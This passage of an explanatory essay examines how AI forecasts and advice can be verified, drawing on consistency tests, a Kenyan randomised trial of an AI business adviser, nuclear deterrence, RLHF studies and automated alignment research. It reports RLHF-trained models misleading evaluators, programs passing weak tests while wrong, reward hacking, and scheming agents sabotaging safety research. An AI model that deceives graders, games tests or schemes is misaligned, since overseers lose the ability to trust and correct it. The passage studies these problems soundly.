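| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Language models can give different answers to the same question by chance. The researchers repeated questions word for word and found that this random variation explained less than a fifth of the large violations. GPT-4 was much more consistent than the older model on every rule except Bayes' rule, which was the most complicated.

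These results date from 2023, and forecasting systems have improved greatly since. *Telling the Future* says that AI forecasters now understand that probabilities add up to 100% but still sometimes misapply probability. More complicated checks may therefore remain useful after a system learns to pass simple ones.

Besides rotating and mirroring chess boards, Fluri and colleagues tested whether the chess program Leela rated positions consistently before and after a move. When a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change who should win, so Leela's rating should stay about the same. It changed by more than 0.25 in 0.05% of 400,000 positions. After Leela's own recommended move, it changed by that much in 0.2% of positions. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, but some remained.

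Random testing also missed many of the failures. The researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines the most promising test positions, to search for boards that Leela would rate inconsistently. This search found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. As with KataGo, a low error rate on ordinary positions poorly predicted what a deliberate search would find.

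Consistency checks are particularly useful for bail decisions, because once a suspect is jailed, nobody can observe whether they would have reoffended if released. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions that made each record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one. These pairs of decisions show that something is wrong, whether or not the suspect would have reoffended.

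They also tested a smaller model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its decision. But when they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped, compared with 7% of its "violation" predictions. The researchers could find that fact only because they had access to the model's internals. Outside users of commercial systems often lack that access.

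### Consistent and still wrong

A system can pass all of these checks and still forecast badly. The forecaster who said 60% when the true chance was 70% could give the opposite outcome a 40% chance, answer every paraphrase of the question identically and obey Bayes' rule. Someone who knows nothing about the world can also pass by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question.

Developers could also train a system to pass particular checks without improving its forecasts. Fluri and colleagues tried a mild version of this by instructing GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large paraphrasing violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and large violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. A good result on a check that developers have trained for is therefore weak evidence that a system's forecasts are consistent overall.

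Fluri and colleagues point to a further problem with forecasts that influence the events they predict. If a trusted system gives a bank a 5% chance of failing, depositors may leave their money there and the bank may survive. If it says 90%, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Either forecast could prove accurate because of how people respond to it. Like the physician who spread typhoid while checking his hunches, the system could build an excellent record partly by causing what it predicted.

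## Business advice in Kenya: confirmation by randomised trial

Nobody can observe how a business that received advice would have done without it, which is the problem Holland described. A *randomised trial* instead chooses at random which businesses are offered the advice, then compares the averages of the two groups. In 2023 researchers in Kenya tested an AI business adviser this way.

### A shop that takes advice and earns more

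Suppose a shop in Nairobi makes a profit of 20,000 Kenyan shillings in May. Its owner asks an AI for advice, follows it, and makes 25,000 in September. To judge the advice, she needs two numbers: the September profit with it and the September profit without it. Statisticians call these the *potential outcomes*. Each row of this table fits everything she knows:

| September profit with the advice | September profit without it |
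|---|---|
| 25,000 | 20,000 |
| 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 25,000 | 28,000 |

In the first row the advice earned the shop 5,000 shillings, in the second it made no difference, and in the third it cost 3,000. The owner sees only the left column, which is the same in every row. She can't work out which row is true from her May profit unless she assumes that nothing else would have changed by September.

That assumption would have been wrong for the average business in the Kenyan trial. Otis, Clarke and colleagues report in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* that businesses without the AI adviser had an average monthly profit of 20,097 shillings before the trial and 25,699 after it began, a rise of 28%. A shop that used the AI and whose profit rose by 25% would have grown slightly less than the average business without it.

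### Why chance should decide who gets the advice

Imagine that someone could see both potential outcomes for four shops, in thousands of shillings:

| Shop | Profit with the advice | Profit without it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | 38 |
| B | 33 | 30 |
| C | 11 | 12 |
| D | 8 | 12 |

The advice helps A and B, harms C and D, and raises profit by 1 on average. In reality each shop reveals only one of its two numbers. If owners decide for themselves, perhaps only A and B, the stronger businesses, will try the AI. Comparing them with C and D gives

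(44 + 33)/2 − (12 + 12)/2 = 26.5,

which is almost entirely a difference between the shops.

If the two shops that get the advice are chosen at random, each of the six possible pairs is equally likely, and the comparison comes out at 26.5, 6.5, 5, −3, −4.5 or −24.5. These average exactly 1, the true effect. A single comparison of four shops is still likely to be far off, but it is no longer biased towards either answer, and the errors shrink as the number of shops grows. A large enough trial can therefore provide ground truth about the average effect of advice, within a margin of error.

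### The trial

Otis and colleagues recruited 640 small business owners through online advertisements. Their businesses included selling food or clothes, farming, and running internet cafés. The owners were 26 years old on average, and about half had finished college, so they may not represent Kenyan business owners in general.

After three surveys, the researchers gave 322 of the owners free access to an AI assistant through WhatsApp. They had instructed it to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions suited to a Kenyan business with little money. The other 318 owners received links to business training guides from the International Labour Organization. The researchers expected the guides to have almost no effect, but sent them so that both groups would feel they had received help. Owners reported their own profits, and those who felt helped might have exaggerated them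 out of politeness.

Four more surveys followed, over roughly two and a half months according to Columbia Business School. The researchers combined each owner's weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one performance index. Almost all owners (97%) completed every survey, so failing businesses dropping out can't have affected the results much.

The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. Average monthly profit after the trial began was 25,987 shillings with the AI and 25,699 without it, a difference of about 1%. The AI group's profit had risen by 37% since the first surveys. A company selling the assistant could have advertised that increase truthfully, but without a control group, no one could have told whether the AI caused it.

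The average combined opposite effects on weaker and stronger businesses. Businesses that had been in the weaker half before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of the AI, while those in the stronger half may have done over 15% better. The evidence for the loss is stronger. If the AI had no effect, gaps as large as those observed would arise by chance less than 1% of the time among the weaker businesses and about 7% of the time among the stronger ones. The effect on stronger businesses is harder to measure because their profits vary more.

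To limit the risk of a chance finding, Otis and colleagues registered in advance that they would compare results by earlier performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT. Only earlier performance made a clear difference, and it still did after they corrected for testing all three.

The result was unexpected because AI's benefits tend to be largest for people with less skill to begin with, according to *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of the research. Most earlier experiments gave people a narrow task, such as writing a press release, whereas the Kenyan owners had to decide which of the AI's suggestions to try.

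The assistant used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, several generations before GPT-6 Astra. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) wrote in an earlier version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* that training the model further or giving the owners more guidance might reduce or reverse the harm. The trial can't show whether a current model would do better.

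### What the trial confirmed

The trial measured the effect of offering the assistant to a group of owners. About one in eight of them never asked it a question, but the results include them. The weaker businesses did worse on average, though some may have benefited.

The trial did not confirm or refute any particular piece of advice. Each owner who used the assistant received about two dozen suggestions, and the researchers compared the businesses only after the owners had chosen which suggestions to use.

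One owner, a milk seller, asked what else to sell. The assistant suggested other dairy products, including yoghurt. The seller later wrote that yoghurt hadn't worked, and the assistant then suggested making cheese. The failure doesn't prove that the yoghurt advice was bad, because the seller had also complained of having no reliable supplier, and a better one might have made yoghurt profitable. Researchers could have tested the suggestion in a trial by randomly choosing which milk sellers received it.

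The same limit applies to the researchers' explanation of the harm. Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they seem to have acted on different parts of it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a café owner who began renting out gaming accessories and a car-wash owner who sold cold drinks to waiting customers. Weaker owners more often cut prices or paid for advertising, which can reduce profit if few new customers come.

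This explanation is plausible, but the trial supports it less firmly than it supports the loss itself, because the assistant was assigned at random while owners chose whether to cut prices. Among weaker owners, about 53% of those with the AI mentioned discounts or advertising when they described changes to their business, compared with 41% of those without it. But 55% of the stronger owners without the AI mentioned them too. Discounts and advertising may suit some businesses and harm others, or the weaker owners may have lost money for another reason.

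Two and a half months is also a short period for judging a business. An owner pays for an advertisement or a new line of stock immediately, but customers may take longer to arrive. Some of the measured loss could therefore be an investment that paid off after the last survey, though the loss could also have grown.

A trial of this size also can't show what would happen if every shop in a town took the same advice. A café that rents out gaming accessories may gain by drawing customers from the café next door, but that gain may disappear if both do it. The researchers checked for such effects between participants and concluded that they could not explain the results, but a national programme would reach many more direct competitors.

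### How many businesses a trial needs

Profits differ so much between businesses that a useful effect is easy to miss. Let d be the effect a trial should detect, as a share of average profit, and s the standard deviation of profit between businesses, also as a share of the average. With the same standards as for the test of a Go move (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a simple comparison needs

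n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)²

businesses in each group. If advice raises profit by 10% and profits vary by as much as their mean, then d is 0.1, s is 1 and n is about 1,570.

The Kenyan businesses varied even more. Their monthly profits averaged 19,550 shillings before the trial, with a standard deviation of 23,420, so s was about 1.2. That raises n to about 2,250, or 4,500 businesses in all. The trial had only about 320 businesses in each group, so a simple comparison of one month's profits could reliably detect only an effect of about 27% or more. Trials with 4,500 businesses do exist, such as Mehmood (2024), *Short Messages Fall Short for Micro-Entrepreneurs*, which tested business training by text message with 4,700 owners in Kenya.

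Otis and colleagues improved on this by surveying each business several times before and after the AI became available. To see how much this can help, suppose that profit has a total variance of 1, half from lasting differences in shop size and half from luck that changes from survey to survey.

- Averaging four later surveys divides the luck by four and leaves the lasting half alone. The variance falls to 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625.
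- The average of three earlier surveys has a variance of 1/2 + 1/6 = 0.667. It shares only the lasting half with the later average, so adjusting for it removes (1/2)² / 0.667 = 0.375.

That leaves a variance of 0.25, so the number of businesses needed in each group falls in proportion, from 1,570 to about 390. Much of the noise came from differences in shop size, and the earlier surveys show which shops were already large.

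Under the same assumptions, and with profits as variable as those in Kenya, a trial with 320 businesses in each group could reliably detect an average effect of about 13%. It would probably miss a true average gain of 5%, so the lack of a detectable effect doesn't rule out a small average benefit from the assistant.

### Other experiments with firms

Several newer trials test similar assistants. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes one that helps business owners in Kampala understand their customers. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* covers 600 unregistered firms, and *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*, a trial in Tanzania, was due to run until the end of 2026. If weaker businesses also do worse with an assistant in these trials, it will be much harder to attribute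 the Kenyan result to something particular to GPT-4 or the owners who took part.

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) describes a related experiment with larger firms, 515 fast-growing start-ups. Researchers told some of them how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those start-ups found 44% more uses for AI than the others, particularly in product development and strategy. The experiment tested information about AI rather than advice from it, and a count of uses doesn't show how many were worthwhile.

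*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment in which 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed proposals for new products. Expert judges rated the proposals, and individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. Because access to AI was randomly assigned, the experiment shows that AI improved the ratings, but the ratings are only a proxy for whether the products would sell.

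A company with many customers can test a single decision on its own. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes experiments at an online retailer with 30,000 to as many as 13 million subjects. In one, 4.8 million consumers saw either product descriptions written by people or the same descriptions with AI-written text added. If the retailer split them equally, and their spending had a standard deviation of ten times its mean because most visitors buy nothing, the test could reliably detect a 2.6% change in average spending. The milk seller in Nairobi has too few customers to test a decision about yoghurt this precisely.

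### Decisions too rare to randomise

A company may consider a merger or entry into a foreign market once in a decade, so it has no large group of similar decisions to randomise. No board would decide at random whether to buy a competitor. Many government decisions have the same problem.

Pooling companies would help less than it does for small shops. If an AI's advice improved the outcome of mergers by 5%, and the standard deviation of outcomes equalled their mean, a simple comparison would need about 6,270 companies in each group to detect the improvement, all facing roughly comparable mergers. Records from before the merger would reduce that number, but probably by less than the earlier surveys did in Kenya, because a merger changes the company. The results might take years to appear. A company's rivals would also make a poor control group, since its merger affects their profits too.

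Researchers could still give an AI adviser to a random half of several hundred companies and compare the two halves some years later. That would measure the average effect of having the adviser across everything the companies used it for, not the effect of any one merger.

Companies can also test parts of a large decision. Before expanding across a new country, a retailer could pick 20 of 40 similar towns at random, open a shop in each and try different prices. It would learn what customers there buy and how much they will pay, but less about how local competitors would respond to 500 shops, because they may ignore 20.

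## Advice to governments: decisions whose alternatives are never seen

A government can't test ways of preventing nuclear war on a small scale first, as a retailer can by opening 20 trial shops before it commits to a new country. A government that chooses badly may not get a second chance. Years of peace don't show that it chose well, because peace can last a long time under a dangerous policy.

### Eighty years without a nuclear war

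*Nuclear deterrence* means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and people often cite this as proof that deterrence works. To see how strong the evidence is, compare two hypotheses. One is that the policy carries a 0.1% risk of nuclear war each year, and the other is that the risk is 1%. If the risk stays constant, the chances of 80 years without a nuclear war are

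0.999^80 ≈ 0.923 and 0.99^80 ≈ 0.448.

The evidence favours the safer hypothesis by only about 2 to 1, so someone who began at even odds should now be 67% confident in it. But under the other hypothesis, the annual risk of nuclear war would be ten times as high. The chance of at least one nuclear war over the next hundred years would be about 63%, compared with about 10% under the safer hypothesis.

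More years of peace would help, but slowly. The same person would need about 325 years without a nuclear war to become 95% confident in the safer hypothesis. A war would be much stronger evidence for the second hypothesis, but the policy is meant to prevent one.

Near misses might seem to offer more data. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Suppose there had been 16 such alarms in 80 years, or 0.2 a year. The yearly risk would be 0.1% if each alarm had a 0.5% chance of leading to war, and 1% if each had a 5% chance. Historians can count the alarms, but the chance that all 16 end peacefully is

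0.995^16 ≈ 0.923 or 0.95^16 ≈ 0.440,

which again favours the safer hypothesis by about 2 to 1. The details of each alarm may add something, but people interpret them differently. Petrov's decision could show that the system had a working safeguard, or that it depended on who was on duty that night.

Even knowing the exact risk would not be enough to judge whether deterrence was the right policy, because nobody has observed the alternatives. A 1% yearly risk would be worth accepting if every alternative carried a 2% risk.

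### Why the record stays ambiguous

The researchers in Kenya could compare averages because they had 640 businesses, but the world has had only one history since 1945. Counting each pair of nuclear-armed rivals separately adds a few cases, though these are not independent, since a war between two countries could draw in others.

Many other things changed during those decades. Countries traded more, signed arms control treaties and, after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. Any of these may have helped to keep the peace. Slow effects cause the same difficulty in everyday policy. A school reform may affect pupils' earnings 20 years later, but by then several governments will have changed the schools again.

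People also disagree about what counts as success. One person may call deterrence a success because no nuclear war has happened. Another may blame it for the wars that nuclear powers fought through smaller countries, or think no benefit could justify threatening to kill millions of civilians. They could still disagree after seeing what would have happened without nuclear weapons. Judging a policy as a whole is often a *fuzzy task*, one without clear criteria for success.

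Advice can change the events that people use to judge it, just as predicting a bank's failure can cause it. Suppose an AI warns that a neighbouring country is planning an attack, and the government moves troops to the border. If the neighbour mobilises in response, the warning seems correct. If the neighbour does nothing, the troops seem to have deterred it. Neither outcome shows whether the warning was right, because both can be taken to confirm it. Targets cause a milder version of this. If a health ministry takes an AI's advice to judge hospitals by their waiting lists, the hospitals may shorten the lists by making them harder to join.

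### Tetlock's political experts

Human advisers have always worked under these conditions, and Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years measuring how well some of them could predict events. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, growth in emerging markets and the risk of war between countries. He published the study in 2005, and *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) summarises it.

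CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) gives a much larger total of 82,361 forecasts. The two totals probably count different things. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that experts rated three possible outcomes for each question, such as whether a government would lose, keep or gain strength at the next election. Dividing 82,361 by three gives about 27,450 questions.

The average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, according to Cato Unbound. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that simple algorithms beat the experts but that other people did worse than the experts. This is more favorable to the experts than Kahneman and Klein's comparison with newspaper readers, perhaps because the two summaries refer to different non-experts.

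Overconfidence can make a knowledgeable person score worse than someone who knows nothing. Suppose an expert picks the right one of three outcomes 45% of the time, but always gives that pick an 80% chance and the others 10% each. The expert's average Brier score is 0.277, where lower is better. Someone who gives every outcome a one-third chance scores 0.222. If the expert had given each pick 45% and split the rest equally, the score would have been 0.215. Tetlock found that experts were overconfident.

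He also studied how they explained their misses. Suppose an expert was almost certain that a federation would break up within five years, and it did not. Tetlock and colleagues describe two common defences:

- **It almost happened.** The expert may point to a referendum on independence that failed by one percentage point.
- **It will still happen.** The expert may say that only the timing was wrong.

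Either defence may be true, so it is hard to dismiss. When a forecast was conditional on a government action, the expert could also object that other conditions had changed, as they always do outside a laboratory. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* examines how often experts use such defences and how well the defences work. Experts with a strong need for definite answers were especially reluctant to admit mistakes. A language model can write all these defences fluently, so a convincing explanation of a failed forecast is weak evidence that the adviser understood the situation.

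The study had limits. Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity, and they had no formal competition to win. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2005) objected that the sample of questions had severe selection bias. If researchers mostly ask questions that experts disagree on, for example, they will miss much of what experts reliably know.

A later tournament, which the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2013, gave more encouraging results. It used more than 200 questions and rewarded accuracy. The winning team, which Tetlock helped to lead, trained its forecasters and combined their estimates statistically. Its best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. But the questions were about events such as changes in oil prices or in a country's leadership. Like the AI forecasting contests, the tournament therefore did not show whether anyone could predict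 a policy's effects.

### Training an AI on approval

If later events cannot show whether an AI's policy advice was good, its developers might ask people to rate it instead. Many developers already train language models on human ratings, with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model called a *reward model* learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

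Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes wrong answers harder to spot. They used two small models, far weaker than today's leading systems. One answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. The evaluators, unlike the researchers, did not know the right answers. For the reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

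Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the answers. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

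On Goldman's measure, approval became weaker evidence. In the best possible case, where evaluators accepted every right answer, the first row implies that they would have been about 2.4 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one before training, and about 1.5 times as likely afterwards. On the programming task, evaluators spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests after training, but the wrong programs now tended to pass those tests.

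Later work casts doubt on how much of this came from ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code. The code cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer from what remained. The reward models received no story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

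Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. They also accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead.

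Given their criticism, the 2024 figures are a poor estimate of what happens when graders can check the facts. But a grader of policy advice is often in the same position as the reward model that was not given the story. Nobody can show the grader what would have happened under the other policy, so the grader may approve of a plausible argument as much as a correct one.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant, with a larger language model in place of human graders. One version learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the grader had seen a simulated result of the purchase. The researchers then tested both versions with 200 people, who rated the assistant before and after learning whether the product met their needs.

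| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two assistants almost the same. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar problem. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, but in a shopping test the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric and evasive wording.

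Liang and colleagues argue that even inaccurate simulated outcomes can help, because the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes if those hopes don't affect the simulation. Developers could try this with policy advice by showing people the simulated effects of a tax reform before they rate the advice. That could reduce the assistant's incentive to mislead, but it would not confirm the advice, since nobody would know whether the simulation was right.

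### When the AI can argue better than its judges

Approval is even less useful if an AI is unusually good at winning it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured AI persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

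The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

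The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

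Participants could barely tell whether the claims were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. A minister's agreement after such a conversation would therefore be weak evidence that the advice was good, unless someone had checked the claims separately.

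Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the policy statements again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Governments often act sooner than that, but they have staff who can check claims and argue the other side. The paid participants talked for a median of 14 minutes in the first experiment, so the results may not apply to a ministry that spends weeks on a decision.

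### What pilots and natural experiments confirm

Governments can test many parts of a policy directly. Before introducing a national programme to help people find work, a ministry could offer it in 40 towns chosen at random from a group of 80. Comparing them with the other 40 would show whether jobseekers in the chosen towns found work sooner. As with the Kenyan trial, the comparison would show less about a national programme, because some participants may have taken jobs that would otherwise have gone to people in neighbouring towns.

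When a government has not randomised a policy, researchers can look for a *natural experiment*, in which circumstances create two similar groups and only one gets the policy. New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992 while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. Economists compared fast-food restaurants on both sides of the border and found no sign that the increase had reduced employment. The comparison assumes that, without the increase, employment would have changed by the same amount in both states. Other economists later used payroll records to dispute the finding, but both sides could examine the evidence.

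Nuclear policy has testable parts too. Engineers can measure how often a warning system raises false alarms, and inspectors can practise finding hidden warheads. Suppose a new defence prevents an attack only if its equipment works, the rival notices it and the rival then decides against attacking. Tests might put the first probability at 99% and the second at 90%. If experts' estimates of the third range from 20% to 80%, the chance that the defence prevents the attack lies between

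0.99 × 0.90 × 0.20 ≈ 18% and 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 71%.

Better tests of the equipment would hardly narrow that range. They would still be worth doing, because a serious fault would be reason enough to reject the advice.

### Conditional forecasts and decision markets

A *conditional forecast* gives the chance of an event if a government takes a certain action. An adviser might put the chance of war at 3% if the country deploys new missiles and 5% if it does not. The government will either deploy the missiles or not, so only one of these forecasts can be checked against what happens. A long record of conditional forecasts can show whether an adviser is well calibrated about the policies governments adopt, but not about the ones they reject.

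*Decision markets* are meant to get both estimates from traders. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* explains how the contracts work. A trader might pay $0.12 for a contract about an event that might follow an action. The trader gets the $0.12 back if nobody takes the action. Otherwise, the contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The price therefore estimates the chance of the event given the action. In *futarchy*, a system of government that the economist Robin Hanson invented, officials would choose the policy with the better market estimate.

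The estimate can be accurate and still lead to the wrong advice. Suppose deploying missiles always halves the risk of war, but a government mostly deploys them when relations are already tense.

| | Risk of war with the missiles | Risk of war without them |
|---|---|---|
| Tense relations | 5% | 10% |
| Calm relations | 0.5% | 1% |

Let tense and calm relations be equally likely, and suppose the government deploys missiles in 80% of tense periods and 20% of calm ones. Traders who know all this, but not whether relations will be tense, should set the two prices to match

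with missiles: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 4.1%;
without missiles: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%.

The missiles halve the risk in both rows, but the market's prices make them look dangerous because a government that deploys missiles is probably already in trouble.

Dynomight makes the same argument in *Prediction market does not imply causation* about the risk of a nuclear launch during the war in Ukraine, where different chains of cause and effect could explain the same probabilities. In an example from *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, whether Kim Jong-Un remains in power affects both Hillary Clinton's chance of becoming US president and the risk of a nuclear attack. The market probability of an attack if she wins is one in three, but part of that figure exists because her victory is evidence about whether Kim is still in power, not because of anything she would do.

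The error disappears if traders know everything relevant that the government knows when it decides. If they knew relations were tense, the prices in the missile example would correctly be 5% and 10%. But governments keep much of what they know about a rival secret. A government could also let a lottery make some of its decisions and count only the bets on those. In those cases, tension would not affect whether missiles were deployed. But if the lottery decided one case in a hundred, traders would get their money back in the other 99, so they would have little reason to do research. Governments are also unlikely to deploy nuclear missiles by lottery, though the method might work for many small decisions about road repairs.

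*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* also points out that a decision market helps choose the policy it is evaluating, whereas a prediction market has no effect on the events it forecasts. Officials would also have to agree on a measure of national welfare to settle the bets, which brings back the disagreement about what counts as success.

### Two governments that used AI

In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often used ChatGPT and Le Chat, a French AI service, for a second opinion. He said he asked what others had done and whether to consider the opposite view. Such advice is very hard to evaluate afterwards. Just to learn how often it changed his decisions, he would have to write down his plans before asking. Even then, nobody would see the results of the plans he dropped.

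The UK government chose a task that people could check. It built an AI tool called Consult to sort responses to public consultations, and in May 2025 it announced the tool's first live use, on a Scottish Government consultation about how to regulate cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Consult identified the main themes in more than 2,000 responses and assigned the responses to them. Officials also read every response. They agreed with the tool most of the time, and their disagreements made little difference to how the themes ranked.

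That check supports using Consult to summarise public opinion, but it doesn't show which regulations would prevent injuries. If Scotland adopts a rule that England does not, researchers could later compare injuries in the two countries, as long as clinics and hospitals in both record them the same way.

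## AI safety research done by AI: errors that may surface too late

If a rule about lip fillers turns out badly, clinics will see the injuries and the government can change the rule. An AI company also learns from what happens after it releases a new system, but the event that proves its safety assessment wrong may be the harm the assessment should have ruled out. Even so, a leading proposal for making very advanced AI safe would have AI systems do much of the research behind such assessments.

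### The plan

*Alignment* researchers look for ways to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Carlsmith wants to automate this work because AI may soon speed up the development of more capable systems. If safety work still depended on a small number of human researchers, they would probably run out of time.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe how such a programme might work.

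1. Developers build AI agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests. They confirm that these agents are not *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
2. The agents and human researchers study how to make the next, more capable generation safe.
3. They combine their results into an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming.
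4. If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy the new agents, which then help to assess the generation after that.

People do less of the work with each round. At first they choose the questions and weigh the evidence. Later the agents invent new measures and write the assessments, while people read the results much as a funder reads reports from the scientists it supports.

A scheming agent could sabotage this research, or the researchers might know that they had failed to find a way to make the next generation safe. Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on a third possibility, in which the assessment is convincing but wrong, even without sabotage, and the developers deploy a dangerous system believing it is safe.

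There is a ground truth about whether a system is scheming, but the most direct test would be to give the system a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe and see whether the system takes it, which nobody can safely do. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the institute, describes such tasks as "unsafe to verify".

In most sciences, later work corrects earlier mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905 led them to give up the idea, which had done little damage in the meantime. Carlsmith argues that research into more capable AI is similar, because developers can try again if a flawed idea ruins a training run. After a flawed safety assessment, they may not get another chance.

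Several deployments without a disaster would be only weak evidence that the assessments were right, because the record would look the same if one of the systems were scheming but had not yet acted. Decades without a nuclear war are similarly weak evidence that deterrence is safe.

### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people can evaluate it, and safety research includes all of them.

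In *number-go-up* work, researchers try to improve a clear measure. For example, they may try to reduce how often a model *reward hacks*, which means cheating to get a good score, perhaps by bypassing the tests on a program it was supposed to write. Researchers can see whether the rate falls, but someone still has to decide whether it measures the right thing.

*Normal science* requires more judgement, because researchers have to design good experiments and interpret the results. In one of Carlsmith's examples, researchers trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became noticeably misaligned. An explanation of this result should predict which other training data would have the same effect. Someone can then test the prediction by training a model on those data.

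In *conceptual research*, people can't test the answer before they need it, so they have to rely on thinking and arguing. Examples include working out how a future AI might cause harm and choosing an overall safety strategy. Carlsmith compares this to philosophy and futurism, where disagreements can last indefinitely. The distinction depends on which tests are available, not on how abstract the ideas are. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could check its mathematics and predictions, so Carlsmith counts it as normal science.

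He is more optimistic about automating the first two kinds because experiments and mathematical checks have helped scientists reach agreement in many fields. AI researchers also have some advantages over biologists, since they can examine and alter a model's internals and repeat many experiments at computer speed. Companies that want to automate other sciences will have to solve similar evaluation problems, so safety researchers may benefit from their work.

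Carlsmith also expects automated experiments to improve the evaluation of conceptual research. For instance, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI helps people find them. But he accepts that a safety assessment is itself partly conceptual, since even with excellent experiments, somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

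### Where the errors collect

Researchers can't directly observe whether an advanced system is safe, so Bowkis and colleagues expect them to rely on proxies. They might measure how often the system lies in an honesty test, look for signs of deception in its internal activity, or train a smaller model to misbehave and check whether their methods detect it. Someone then has to judge how much the result reveals about the system the researchers plan to deploy.

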